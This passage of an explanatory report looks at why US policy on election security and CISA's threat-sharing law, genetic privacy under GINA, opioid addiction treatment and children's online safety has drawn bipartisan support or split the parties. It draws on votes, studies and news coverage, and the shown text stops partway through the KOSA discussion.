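Election security became more partisan. Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 presidential election, and American intelligence agencies concluded that they had wanted to help Trump, so any discussion of the attack raised questions about his victory. Congress agreed to give the states hundreds of millions of dollars for election security, but in 2019 only one House Republican voted for a bill that would have required paper ballots and security standards. Republicans objected that it would give the federal government too much control over elections, which the states run. Either the dispute over the 2016 election or the change from grants to requirements could explain the split.

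CISA was drawn into this conflict in November 2020, when election officials, including some from the agency, called that month's election the most secure in American history. Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him the election, fired the agency's director, Christopher Krebs.

The agency had also begun working against foreign disinformation during Trump's first term. In 2020, when state and local officials reported false claims about voting, it forwarded their reports to social media companies. Many of the posts came from Americans. Supporters saw this as protecting elections, but many Republicans saw it as the government pressing companies to censor conservatives. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over such contacts because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused their harm. The Court did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

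After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration ended the disinformation work and made much broader cuts. Nearly a third of CISA's staff, almost 1,000 people, have left or lost their jobs (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The agency has begun to rebuild under an acting director, Nick Andersen. As of September 2026, it had about 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

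### The information-sharing law since 2025

The dispute over disinformation has also disrupted the 2015 law, which has nothing to do with social media. Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and its protections expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress restored them in November, let them lapse again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and then extended them, first to September 30 and later to December 11.

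Hardly anyone opposes the law itself. The Trump administration has asked for a multiyear renewal, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend the law through 2035. In November 2026, 35 industry groups, including ones representing banks and utilities, asked Congress for the same thing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

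The main obstacle to renewing the cyber information-sharing law has been Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul wants any long renewal to forbid federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, and he has angrily criticized CISA's past efforts to influence what platforms removed. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency, CISA. Peters and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have proposed extending the law unchanged for ten years.

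The House committee and many Republicans want to renew the law, so the dispute does not follow party lines. But a partisan grievance about one part of cybersecurity has spread to another.

The lapses have done less visible damage than the law's supporters feared. About a month into the first lapse, Andersen said information sharing was "holding steady," according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share warnings, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change," though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections, so a permanent end to the law could have a larger effect.

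On December 8, 2026, House leaders introduced a spending bill that would extend the law to March 19, 2027. Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who co-sponsored the ten-year extension, to replace Paul as chair.

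## Why did genetic privacy pass almost unanimously, and why did it take 13 years?

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Hardly anyone in Congress voted against it. Yet Louise Slaughter, a Democratic representative from New York, introduced the first version in 1995, and the Senate approved the bill unanimously twice before the House voted on it.

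### What the law forbids

A genetic test can show that a healthy person is at risk of a disease. Anyone who inherits one faulty copy of the gene behind Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, can expect to develop it, but most risky genes only raise the odds of getting a disease.

Under GINA, a health insurer cannot refuse healthy people or charge them more because of a genetic risk, and it cannot require a genetic test. An employer with 15 or more workers cannot use genetic information to decide whom to hire, fire or promote, and generally cannot ask for it or buy it. The law counts family medical history as genetic information, because a parent's illness is a clue to a child's genes.

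Dollar General paid $1 million in 2023 to settle a lawsuit over this rule. The retailer had required applicants for warehouse jobs in Alabama to say whether their relatives had had cancer, diabetes or heart disease, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2025), which enforces the employment half of the law. Asking is illegal even if the employer ignores the answer. But a manager who reads in a newspaper that an employee's father died of Huntington's disease hasn't broken the law unless the manager acts on the information or passes it on.

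GINA does not cover illnesses that have already been diagnosed. In 2009 a health insurer could not charge a new customer more for carrying a breast cancer gene, but it could charge her more if she already had breast cancer. *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (Slaughter, 2013), Slaughter's own account of the campaign, explains that extending the law to diagnosed genetic conditions would have protected a child born with epilepsy but not one who developed it after a head injury. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 later stopped health insurers from turning people away because of existing illnesses.

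### Thirteen years in Congress

Slaughter's first bill covered only health insurance. By mid-1998 more than 200 House members had cosponsored it, but the Republican committee chairs would not take it up. She tried a discharge petition, which brings a bill straight to the floor if 218 members sign. It failed, probably because majority members who sign are openly defying their leaders, which is much riskier than cosponsoring. Slaughter also had to persuade colleagues that the bill had nothing to do with cloning.

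In 1999 she added the rules for employers, which drew stronger opposition from a coalition of business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The coalition said that disability law already covered the problem and that the bill would expose employers to lawsuits over paperwork. President George W. Bush endorsed a ban on genetic discrimination in June 2001, but after the September 11 attacks Congress turned to homeland security. The bill then passed the Senate in three successive Congresses, as the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)* records.

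| Congress | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Passed 95–0 | 242 cosponsors, no vote |
| 2005–2006 | Passed 98–0 | 244 cosponsors, no vote |
| 2007–2008 | Passed 95–0 | Passed 420–3, then 414–1 in its final form |

In 2003–2004 and again in 2005–2006, the House bill had more cosponsors than the 218 votes it needed to pass, but House leaders didn't schedule a vote. In April 2004 the newsletter CongressDaily called the delay a "textbook case of obstruction by inertia," according to California Healthline's *Bill To Ban Discrimination Based on Genetic Testing Stalled in House*. Majority Leader Tom DeLay, who had tried to repeal the ozone rules in 1995, had ordered the bill held. Speaker Dennis Hastert appeared to have ignored a plea from Bill Frist, the Republican leader of the Senate. John Boehner, chair of the House education and workforce committee, held a hearing but no vote.

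Slaughter then let a Republican, Judy Biggert of Illinois, introduce the bill in 2005. O'Reilly (2005) reported in *Bill barring genetic discrimination stalls in the House* that by that September it still hadn't received a hearing in the new Congress. Boehner's spokesman said the chairman didn't want more mandates on employers who offered medical benefits.

Democrats won both chambers in the 2006 elections, and the House passed the bill in April 2007. The business coalition had written to members opposing the bill three months earlier, but this turned almost no votes against it on the floor. To stop the bill in earlier years, the coalition had needed to persuade only the few people who controlled the schedule.

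A few House Republicans blocked the bill even though their president supported it and their party's Senate leaders had brought it to a vote. The change of majority makes the delay look like a difference between the parties, and Slaughter partly describes it that way. She credits the first two Senate votes to a promise by Democratic leaders, but Republicans controlled the Senate both times. A sponsor in the skeptical party can win votes for a bill without being able to get it onto the floor.

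Slaughter also suspected that some senators had voted yes because they knew the House would not act. The bill did meet resistance in the Senate once it could become law. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, placed a hold on it, partly because he feared more lawsuits against employers and insurers. He and other Republicans also worried that the text would leave embryos and fetuses unprotected, which could have drawn the bill into the abortion dispute. The sponsors thought the text already protected both but made small changes, and Coburn released his hold in April 2008. The Senate then voted 95 to 0 for a bill that could become law, so the earlier support was probably mostly sincere. The House agreed to the changes on May 1, and Bush signed the law on May 21.

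Public opinion had been just as lopsided. In a 2004 survey that Slaughter cites, 80 percent of Americans opposed letting health insurers see their genetic information, and over 90 percent opposed letting employers see it. But few voters would have known that the bill was stuck, let alone punished a committee chair for it. Congress also faced no deadline like the one for Y2K and no court order like the one that pushed the EPA to act on ozone. This fits the idea that obscure hazards keep bipartisan support but take longer to lead to a law.

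### Why legislate with so few cases?

A lawyer for the Chamber of Commerce told O'Reilly that GINA looked like "a law in search of a problem," and documented cases of genetic discrimination were indeed rare.

In the best-known case, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railroad tested or tried to test 36 workers for a genetic marker without their knowledge or consent. The workers had reported carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the hand, as a work injury, and a positive result could have helped the railroad argue that their jobs had not caused it. In 2002 the railroad agreed to pay up to $2.2 million but denied breaking the law. The EEOC (2002) had not found that the railroad used the tests to screen out employees, and it brought the case under existing disability law. The case gave GINA's supporters an example of secret testing, but opponents could argue that it showed a new law was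 unnecessary.

Slaughter had older examples too. In the 1970s, employers and insurers discriminated against Black Americans after tests for sickle cell disease, a genetic blood disorder. In a 1996 study, 13 percent of respondents believed they or a relative had lost or been denied a job because of a genetic condition, though the study did not measure what employers had done.

The argument that fear of discrimination was itself doing harm did not depend on past cases. People afraid of losing their insurance may skip a test that could save their lives or refuse to join medical research. Francis Collins, who led the government's effort to map human genes, said that in three cancer studies a third of the eligible people dropped out after hearing that no federal law protected them, according to Workplace Fairness' *A Bill For People With D.N.A*. Some may have had other reasons, and the warning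 itself may have frightened others. But if fear was keeping patients away, a ban could help even if insurers had never planned to use the tests.

Genetic discrimination was also a risk for both parties' voters. Scientists think everyone carries dozens of genetic flaws, so any member of Congress could have a risky gene or a child with one. Bush gave conservatives their own reason to support a ban when he said that judging healthy people by a genetic predisposition violated the country's belief in "equal treatment and individual merit."

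Because the law came early, it also stopped little that companies were already doing. By 2005 all but three states already restricted how health insurers could use genetic information, and 33 states had rules for employers. Few companies had built a business on genetic screening. Banning the practice would have been harder after insurers had come to depend on it.

### What the sponsors left out

GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Its sponsors agreed to these exclusions while negotiating with insurers and employers, much as sponsors of some later AI bills accepted weaker rules to keep bipartisan support.

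Insurers worried that customers would know more about their own risks than the companies did. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a $100,000 life insurance policy, and 10 of them will die before it ends. The insurer must pay out $1 million, so it needs $1,000 from each customer, ignoring its other costs. Now suppose 10 more people join because they have learned from a genetic test that they will die within that time, and the insurer can't ask about it. The payout doubles to $2 million, and each of the 1,010 customers must pay about $1,980. Some healthy customers will leave at that price, which will push the price up further.

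Slaughter argued that health insurance was different from other kinds of insurance because people use it gradually over many years, rather than collecting one large payment. She meant to address the other kinds in separate legislation.

Other limits were not concessions. For example, GINA doesn't apply to members of the armed forces, because the insurance laws it amended don't cover them. Slaughter wrote that she had not known this when Congress passed the bill.

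The Chamber's coalition didn't get everything it wanted either. In 2004 it had asked for a federal law that would override state laws and have an expiration date. Makers of microbeads later got a federal law that overrode state laws, but GINA left stronger state laws in force.

### Has the law worked?

Nobody can say how much genetic discrimination GINA has prevented, because it wasn't measured beforehand. Slaughter acknowledged this but still regarded the enforcement cases as evidence of success.

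Workers filed 201 GINA complaints with the EEOC in fiscal year 2010 and 361 in 2023, fewer than one in 200 of all the complaints the agency received that year. Of the 1,350 GINA complaints the agency closed between 2016 and 2020, about a fifth ended with a benefit for the worker or a finding that the complaint had merit, according to the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021). There may be few complaints because the law deters employers, because employers were never very interested in workers' genes, or because workers don't know the law exists.

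There is good evidence for that last possibility. In a 2011 survey, only 16 percent of Americans had heard of GINA. *Primary Care Physician Experiences with Integrated Population-Scale Genetic Testing* describes a survey of primary care doctors in which about a third knew nothing about the law and only 4 percent knew it well. Over 90 percent were concerned that life insurers would discriminate against their patients, which GINA allows, but 60 percent were also concerned that health insurers would, which it forbids.

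### The wellness dispute of 2017

Nine years after GINA passed, a House committee split along party lines over an exception to it. Many employers run wellness programs, which reward workers for answering health questions or having medical screenings. On March 8, 2017, the education and workforce committee approved a bill to exempt these programs from parts of GINA and of disability law, with all 22 Republicans who voted in favor and all 17 Democrats against. Mukherjee (2017) warned in *It Might Soon Be Legal for Employers to Force You Into a Genetic Test* that workers who refused to take part could pay 30 percent more for health insurance.

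Republicans on the House Education and the Workforce Committee said in their bill summary, *Preserving Employee Wellness Programs Act*, that the bill would give employers legal certainty and help lower health costs, and called it part of "repealing Obamacare" (the Affordable Care Act). The committee's Democrats called the bill a threat to workers' privacy and civil rights in their *Minority Views* (2017), and complained that the majority was moving it while other committees worked on repeal.

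The fight over Obamacare probably explains much of the split. CIAB's *House Education and Workforce Committee Markup Summary* (2017), from an insurance brokers' association, reports that the committee approved a bill unrelated to genetics, on health plans for groups of small employers, by the same 22 to 17 vote on the same day. But the wellness bill was more controversial, and Democrats objected to it specifically over privacy. The parties had agreed in 2008 on a general ban, but not on how far to relax it to help employers cut health costs. The wellness bill's five cosponsors were all Republicans, and it never got a vote in the full House.

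### Genetic data after 23andMe

GINA restricts what employers and health insurers do with genetic information, but it doesn't stop a testing company from selling that information. This gap drew attention in March 2025, when 23andMe, which had tested the saliva of millions of customers, filed for bankruptcy. In 2023, hackers had stolen data on 6.9 million of those customers. The company sold its samples and genetic data to the TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit created by 23andMe's founder, Anne Wojcicki (Smalley, 2026, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*).

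That May, Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the Don't Sell My DNA Act to restrict such sales in bankruptcy. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the case in June. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Don't Sell My DNA Act*, listed the bill as having bipartisan support but still in committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

State officials have done more. In July 2026, 42 attorneys general announced an $18 million settlement over the stolen data, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont AG joins multistate genetic data breach settlement in 23andMe bankruptcy* (2026). California pursued its own case. A bankruptcy judge ruled in July that the state could not seek damages, but it reached a $6 million settlement in October. That settlement, which was awaiting court approval when the state announced it, preserves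 customers' right to have their data deleted.

Utah and South Dakota, both led by Republicans, enacted genetic privacy laws in 2026, Inside Privacy reported. In Rhode Island, where Democrats hold a large majority, the state senate voted 37 to 0 for a bill to regulate companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers, according to the Franklin Observer's *RI Takes Lead on Genetic Data Privacy*. States also acted before Congress the first time. Wisconsin barred health insurers from using genetic information in 1991, 17 years before GINA.

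## Why did both parties treat opioid addiction as a disease?

Few people could name a victim of genetic discrimination when Congress banned it, but opioids killed more than 564,000 Americans between 1999 and 2020, according to *Understanding the Opioid Overdose Epidemic*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Opioids are the family of drugs that includes morphine, heroin and fentanyl.

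In 2016 and 2018, Congress passed three laws that treated people addicted to opioids mainly as patients. No more than 26 members of either chamber voted against any of them. In the 1980s, the parties had agreed almost as widely on long prison sentences for drug crimes.

### From pills to fentanyl

Opioids relieve pain but slow breathing, and an overdose can stop it. CDC's *Understanding the Epidemic* divides the rise in deaths into three waves. In the 1990s doctors began prescribing far more opioid painkillers, partly because manufacturers told them that patients rarely became addicted. Deaths from heroin rose quickly from 2010, as many people who had started on pills switched to heroin, which was cheaper. From 2013 traffickers increasingly sold illegally made fentanyl, which is about 50 times as strong as heroin.

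Overdose deaths from all drugs reached nearly 108,000 in 2022. They fell to an estimated 69,973 in 2025, and 44,564 of those deaths involved opioids, according to the CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). The CDC predicts 67,798 deaths for the year ending in March 2026. That is still close to the toll in 2017, when the epidemic was already a national emergency.

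The decline is uneven, with deaths falling in 842 counties but rising in 430 (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). The CDC's possible explanations include addiction treatment, changes in the illegal drug supply, and wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. It has not measured how much each one contributed, so the decline is weak evidence that the federal laws worked.

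### Patients or criminals?

Doctors who call addiction a disease mean that repeated drug use changes the brain, and that patients may relapse years later, much as people with asthma do. Methadone and buprenorphine, two opioids that relieve withdrawal and craving, cut a patient's risk of dying by roughly half. Prisoners often lose access to this treatment. Their tolerance also falls, so their first dose of opioids after release can be fatal.

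The older view was that drug users had chosen to break the law and that punishment would deter others. In 1986 the basketball player Len Bias died after taking cocaine. His death set off a panic about crack, a smokable form of the drug, although R Street's *The EQUAL Act and the Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity* points out that he had used powder. Congress quickly passed a law that set the same five-year minimum sentence for selling five grams of crack as for selling 500 grams of powder. The House first passed the bill 392 to 16.

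The 1992 Republican platform called for fines and prison for drug users. The 2016 platform described how opioids harmed rural communities and urged Congress to agree on a treatment bill. *Treatment Versus Punishment* (Kim, Morgan and Nyhan, 2021) contrasts the two platforms but notes that both parties had largely endorsed the earlier, punitive approach. Seeing addiction as a disease therefore helps explain why the parties moved from agreeing on punishment to agreeing on treatment, but not why they agreed in the first place.

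### The laws and the money

| Law | Final votes | What it did | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act, 2016 | House 407–5, Senate 92–2 | Set up grants and let more clinicians prescribe buprenorphine | Too little money |
| 21st Century Cures Act, 2016 | House 392–26, Senate 94–5 | Gave states $1 billion for the epidemic over two years | Short-lived funding, and looser drug approval rules |
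| SUPPORT Act, 2018 | House 393–8, Senate 98–1 | Renewed the state grants and expanded Medicaid coverage of treatment | Far too small for the number of deaths |
| SUPPORT reauthorization, 2025 | House 366–57, Senate by unanimous consent | Renewed programs through 2030 | The administration was cutting the agency that ran them |

Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote the Senate version of the Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, *Whitehouse, Portman, Klobuchar, Ayotte Cheer Final Passage*, 2016). The Republicans, Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, were both running for re-election in 2016 in states with very high death rates. Portman said Congress had for the first time "treated addiction like the disease that it is" (Ware, *Congress passes first major U.S. bill against opiate addiction*, 2016). He exaggerated, since in 2000 Congress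 had allowed doctors to prescribe buprenorphine from their offices.

The act extended that permission to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It also let patients fill part of a painkiller prescription, so that fewer unused pills would be left in medicine cabinets. But it authorized only $181 million a year, and Congress still had to provide the money in a separate bill. Democrats had asked for about $900 million.

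The debate in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on S. 524, Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act of 2016* (2016) shows that the parties disagreed about funding. Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, said she had planned to oppose the bill so that President Obama could veto it until Republicans added money. Bob Goodlatte, a Republican committee chairman, said that spending bills already included hundreds of millions of dollars for the epidemic. Pelosi replied that this money would come out of other health programs, whereas Congress usually paid for emergencies with new money. She let the bill pass anyway, and the only two senators who voted against the final version were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*.

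Democrats got much of the money in December, through the Cures Act. The National Council's *Congress Sends 21st Century Cures to White House* noted that Congress still had to approve the second of the act's two $500 million installments. The House passed the bill with votes from 218 Republicans and 174 Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House approves sprawling bill that would expand medical research* (2016). The vote alone is weak evidence of the parties' views on opioids, because most of the bill dealt with medical research and drug approval.

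The SUPPORT Act continued the grants at $500 million a year (Congressional Digest, *Congress Approves Opioid Package*, 2018). It also required Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to cover every approved medication for opioid addiction. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings, both Democrats, had instead proposed a ten-year, $100 billion plan modeled on the federal response to AIDS.

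Republican support for the spending weakened later. When the House voted in 2021 to renew and expand the state grants, all 46 no votes came from Republicans, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 320*. But 163 of the 209 Republicans who voted (78 percent) supported the bill.

Many of the SUPPORT Act's authorizations expired in September 2023. Congress kept funding most of the programs, but the reauthorization did not become law until President Trump signed it in December 2025. Majorities of both parties in the House voted for the bill, and only 57 members voted against it. Some Democrats objected that renewing the programs would do little while the administration was dismissing the people who ran them.

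### Whose deaths moved Congress?

Kim and colleagues tested whether members of the House responded to overdoses in their own districts. They collected drug bills from 1983 to 2016 and recorded whether each promoted treatment or increased penalties for users, leaving out bills aimed only at dealers. They matched the sponsors to the previous year's death rates in their districts. The data covered 1,243 legislators.

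The study compared each member across different years and allowed for changes that affected a whole region at once. Comparing safe Democratic seats with rural Republican ones would have been misleading, because their members differ in many other ways.

Members sponsored more treatment bills after opioid deaths rose in their districts. In a typical year, only about 1 percent of members sponsored one. A large increase in a district's opioid deaths, of two standard deviations, raised the probability that its member would sponsor a bill by 1.5 percentage points, more than doubling it. Republicans and Democrats did not differ measurably in how they responded. This supports the idea that the response to a hazard is more likely to stay bipartisan if the hazard harms both parties' voters.

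But members' responses varied with the race of the people who died and the drug involved. A similarly large increase in white overdose deaths raised the probability of sponsoring a treatment bill by 1.3 percentage points. Overdose deaths among Black residents had no such effect, and in one version of the analysis they predicted fewer treatment bills. Cocaine deaths did not lead to more treatment bills either, though those estimates are imprecise. If the whole country had simply come to see addiction as an illness, recent cocaine deaths should have prompted some treatment bills too.

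The study is limited because it measured who sponsored bills, which few members do, and not how members voted. It found no measurable difference by the victims' race in cosponsorship, which only requires members to add their names to a colleague's bill. Cosponsorship of punitive bills also rose with opioid deaths, so members' sympathy for patients did not stop them from supporting harsher penalties.

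Experiments give more direct evidence that race affects how people think about treatment. Researchers interviewed by the Niskanen Center showed white Americans different news stories about opioid users. Sympathetic stories increased support for treatment, especially when the users were white. Sympathetic portrayals probably made the case for treating addiction as a disease more persuasive, but they don't explain why the parties agreed, because both parties had also supported the crack laws at a time when the news mostly showed Black users.

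Low public attention can't be the whole explanation either. In 1989, 64 percent of Americans called drugs the country's most important problem, compared with 2 percent in December 2018, when far more people were dying from them. Congress reached broad agreement in both periods. Public alarm may have made punishment more attractive in the 1980s by giving politicians more to gain from sounding tough.

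### Prescriptions and families

Many opioid addictions began with pills that a doctor had prescribed, to the user or to someone else. That made it harder to blame the user and easier to blame a company. Kim and colleagues studied methamphetamine partly to separate this explanation from race, because most of its users were white but few had started with a prescription. If the medical origin of opioid addiction explained the treatment bills, methamphetamine deaths should have led to fewer of them than opioid deaths did, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether this happened.

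Some politicians in both parties had also seen addiction in their own families. Carly Fiorina, a Republican candidate for president, spoke in a 2015 debate about her stepdaughter's death. Tammy Baldwin, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, later described her mother's addiction to prescription drugs. Such experiences may explain why some politicians worked hard on the issue, but most of the 407 House members who voted for the 2016 act had not told stories like these.

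Among voters, personal experience mattered less than party. For *Concentrated Burdens* (2019), De Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson surveyed about 2,000 adults in August and September 2018, just before Congress passed the SUPPORT Act. They asked about a $100 million state program for addiction medication. Half the respondents read that people with above-average incomes would pay $55 each and everyone else $5. The other half read that residents of areas with high opioid use would pay the $55. The researchers also asked about a new treatment clinic, randomly described as either two miles or a quarter mile from the respondent's home.

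| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, with higher earners paying more | 69.3% | 41.6% | 27.7 points |
| Treatment, with high-use areas paying more | 50.8% | 35.9% | 14.9 points |
| Clinic two miles away | 63.4% | 39.0% | 24.4 points |
| Clinic a quarter of a mile away | 48.6% | 23.5% | 25.1 points |

None of the four proposals had majority support among Republicans, though some respondents were neutral rather than opposed. Moving the clinic closer reduced support by about 15 points in both parties. According to the study's *Supplementary Appendix*, people who knew someone with an opioid addiction were 12 points more likely to support the distant clinic, about half the difference between the parties.

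The survey results contrast sharply with the House's 393 to 8 vote for the SUPPORT Act that September. The survey questions specified a cost and a location, while the Act neither required people to accept a clinic on their street nor specified how much they would pay. Money also mattered to voters. When higher earners would pay more, Republicans with below-average incomes were much closer to Democrats in their views than richer Republicans were.

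### Where the agreement ended

Brookings (2024) finds "strong and continuing partisan divides" in attitudes toward addiction and in support for evidence-based treatments. In Congress, the clearest divide has been over Medicaid, which covers about four in ten nonelderly adults with an opioid addiction.

In 2017 Senate Republicans tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, including its expansion of Medicaid. Their leaders offered $45 billion for addiction treatment to win over Portman and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, but the repeal failed. In 2025 Republicans passed a law, without any Democratic votes, that will reduce federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years. They still treated addiction as an illness, exempting people with addictions from the law's new work requirement, although patients may lose coverage if they can't prove that they qualify.

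Supervised consumption sites, where people use their own illegal drugs while staff watch for overdoses, have divided Democrats. Two opened in New York City in 2021, but in 2022 Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a bill to allow them in three cities. Nearly all Republicans oppose them. Supporters argue that a patient has to survive to recover, while opponents think the sites condone drug use. Federal law prohibits running a place for illegal drug use.

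Fentanyl revived the debate over punishment. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 permanently placed chemical variants of fentanyl in the most restricted legal category, where they had been placed temporarily since 2018. Trafficking 100 grams of a mixture containing such a variant carries a ten-year minimum sentence. Supporters said chemists could otherwise evade the law by slightly altering the drug. Many Democrats objected that the bill relied on mandatory sentences and included no money for treatment.

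In February 2025 the House passed the bill 312 to 108. Nearly every Republican voted for it, but only 98 of 205 Democrats (48 percent) did, a party gap of about 52 points. The Senate passed its version 84 to 16, with most Democrats in favor, and the House approved that version 321 to 104 in June. Democrats were divided, but many still accepted long sentences for dealers. The two parties had applied the idea of addiction as a disease to people who used drugs, and had never agreed to be lenient with those who sold them.

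The parties split much more sharply when fentanyl became part of the dispute over borders and presidential power. Trump imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China in early 2025, saying the three countries had not done enough to stop the drug. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, with every Democrat but only four Republicans in favor. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorize tariffs.

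The administration has also cut the programs that Congress renewed. In January 2026 it canceled about $2 billion in addiction and mental health grants, then restored them within about a day after members of both parties protested. *Drug overdose deaths declined in 2025* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the federal agency responsible for addiction services has lost half its staff over two years. Continued bipartisan support for the grants does not guarantee that the agency can run the programs well.

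### A common target

The companies that made and distributed opioid painkillers had influence in both parties. In April 2016, three months before the addiction act, Congress made it harder for the Drug Enforcement Administration to freeze suspicious shipments. Distributors had lobbied for the change, and neither chamber held a roll-call vote. Few voters knew about the change until a newspaper and television investigation reported it in 2017. In this case, low public attention helped the parties agree to weaken a protection.

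State attorneys general from both parties were already suing the companies. Jim Hood, a Mississippi Democrat, sued several manufacturers in 2015, and Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, did so in 2017. Both accused the manufacturers of misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Thousands of cities and counties brought similar cases, many against distributors that had filled implausibly large orders from pharmacies.

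The lawsuits appealed to officials of both parties. Democrats could hold large corporations responsible, and Republicans could pay for treatment without raising taxes. Attorneys general could sue without a legislature's approval, and since most are elected, they could take credit with voters for any money they won. The lawsuits also supported the view that addiction is a disease, because they blamed the epidemic on the companies' conduct rather than the patients' character.

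Companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion in opioid settlements. The largest, which Johnson & Johnson and three distributors completed in 2022, was worth up to $26 billion. State and local governments must spend most of that money responding to the epidemic. Officials had learned from the 1998 tobacco settlement, which let states spend most of the money on things unrelated to tobacco.

Attorneys general found it easier to agree on whom to sue than on which settlement to accept. When Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, offered a settlement in 2019, most Republican attorneys general supported it. Most Democrats wanted more money from the Sackler family, which owned the company. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a later version of the settlement because it protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by other people. Every eligible state then joined a $7.4 billion settlement,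 which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025. Attorneys general of both parties have since brought similar cases against social media companies over harm to children.

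## Where do the parties agree and split on children's online safety?

Both parties in Congress want to protect children online, and they have passed laws together on children's data and on intimate images posted without consent. They have had less success regulating the design of social media. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, but it was still not law in early December 2026.

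### A law about data

In early 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, surveyed children's websites. It found that 89 percent collected personal information from children and that fewer than a tenth gave parents any control over it. That October Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), written by Senators Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican. The law requires the operator of a website aimed at children, or one who knows a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information.

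The same spending package contained a second law with a similar name, the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material considered harmful to them. Courts blocked that law before it took effect because it would also have restricted what adults could read and publish, and the government never enforced it. COPPA is still in force. It restricts what companies do with data, which raises fewer free-speech problems than restricting what people see.

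COPPA also has a gap that later bills have tried to close. A general website has no duties to a child under the law if it doesn't know the child's age, so many sites only ask for a birth date, and children enter false ones.

### Three reasons to protect children

Lawmakers support these bills for different reasons. Some want to limit the power of large technology companies, which make more money the longer children stay on their apps. This view is common among Democrats and populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley of Missouri. Others, more often Republicans, want parents to have the final say over what their children do online. Members of both parties also worry about depression, eating disorders and suicide in children.

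One rule can serve all three aims. If an app must turn off autoplay for a 13-year-old unless a parent turns it back on, the company loses some of her attention, her parents decide whether she has it, and she may sleep better. But the aims conflict when a gay 15-year-old wants to read about sexuality without his parents knowing. Stronger parental controls could cut him off from information that helps him.

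Voters broadly agree too. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81 percent of adults favored requiring parental consent for minors to open a social media account, a share too large to come mainly from one party.

### What the duty of care would require

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal research at Facebook, now called Meta, suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, held hearings on the findings and introduced KOSA in February 2022.

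The bill's central provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. The version the Senate passed required platforms to use reasonable care in designing features to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors. These harms included depression, anxiety, eating disorders, compulsive use, bullying, sexual exploitation and the promotion of drugs.

Suppose a 14-year-old watches one video about dieting, and the app then recommends hundreds about extreme weight loss. The FTC could argue that a careful company would have changed its recommendation system, but the company would not have to stop her from searching for such videos herself.

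Supporters compare this to a toy maker's duty to design safe toys. Critics reply that a recommendation system selects which speech people see, so regulating its design also regulates speech. A company can't be sure what a regulator will consider reasonable, so its safest response may be to hide a whole subject from teenagers, including posts by people who have recovered from an eating disorder.

### Opposite fears of censorship

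LGBTQ groups feared that a conservative official would treat information about gender identity as a cause of depression. Blackburn added to this fear in a 2023 video when she listed protecting children from "the transgender in this culture" among conservative priorities. Her office denied that the remark referred to the bill. In February 2024 the sponsors changed the bill so that only the FTC, and not state attorneys general, could enforce the duty of care. GLAAD and several other LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition, but the American Civil Liberties Union did not.

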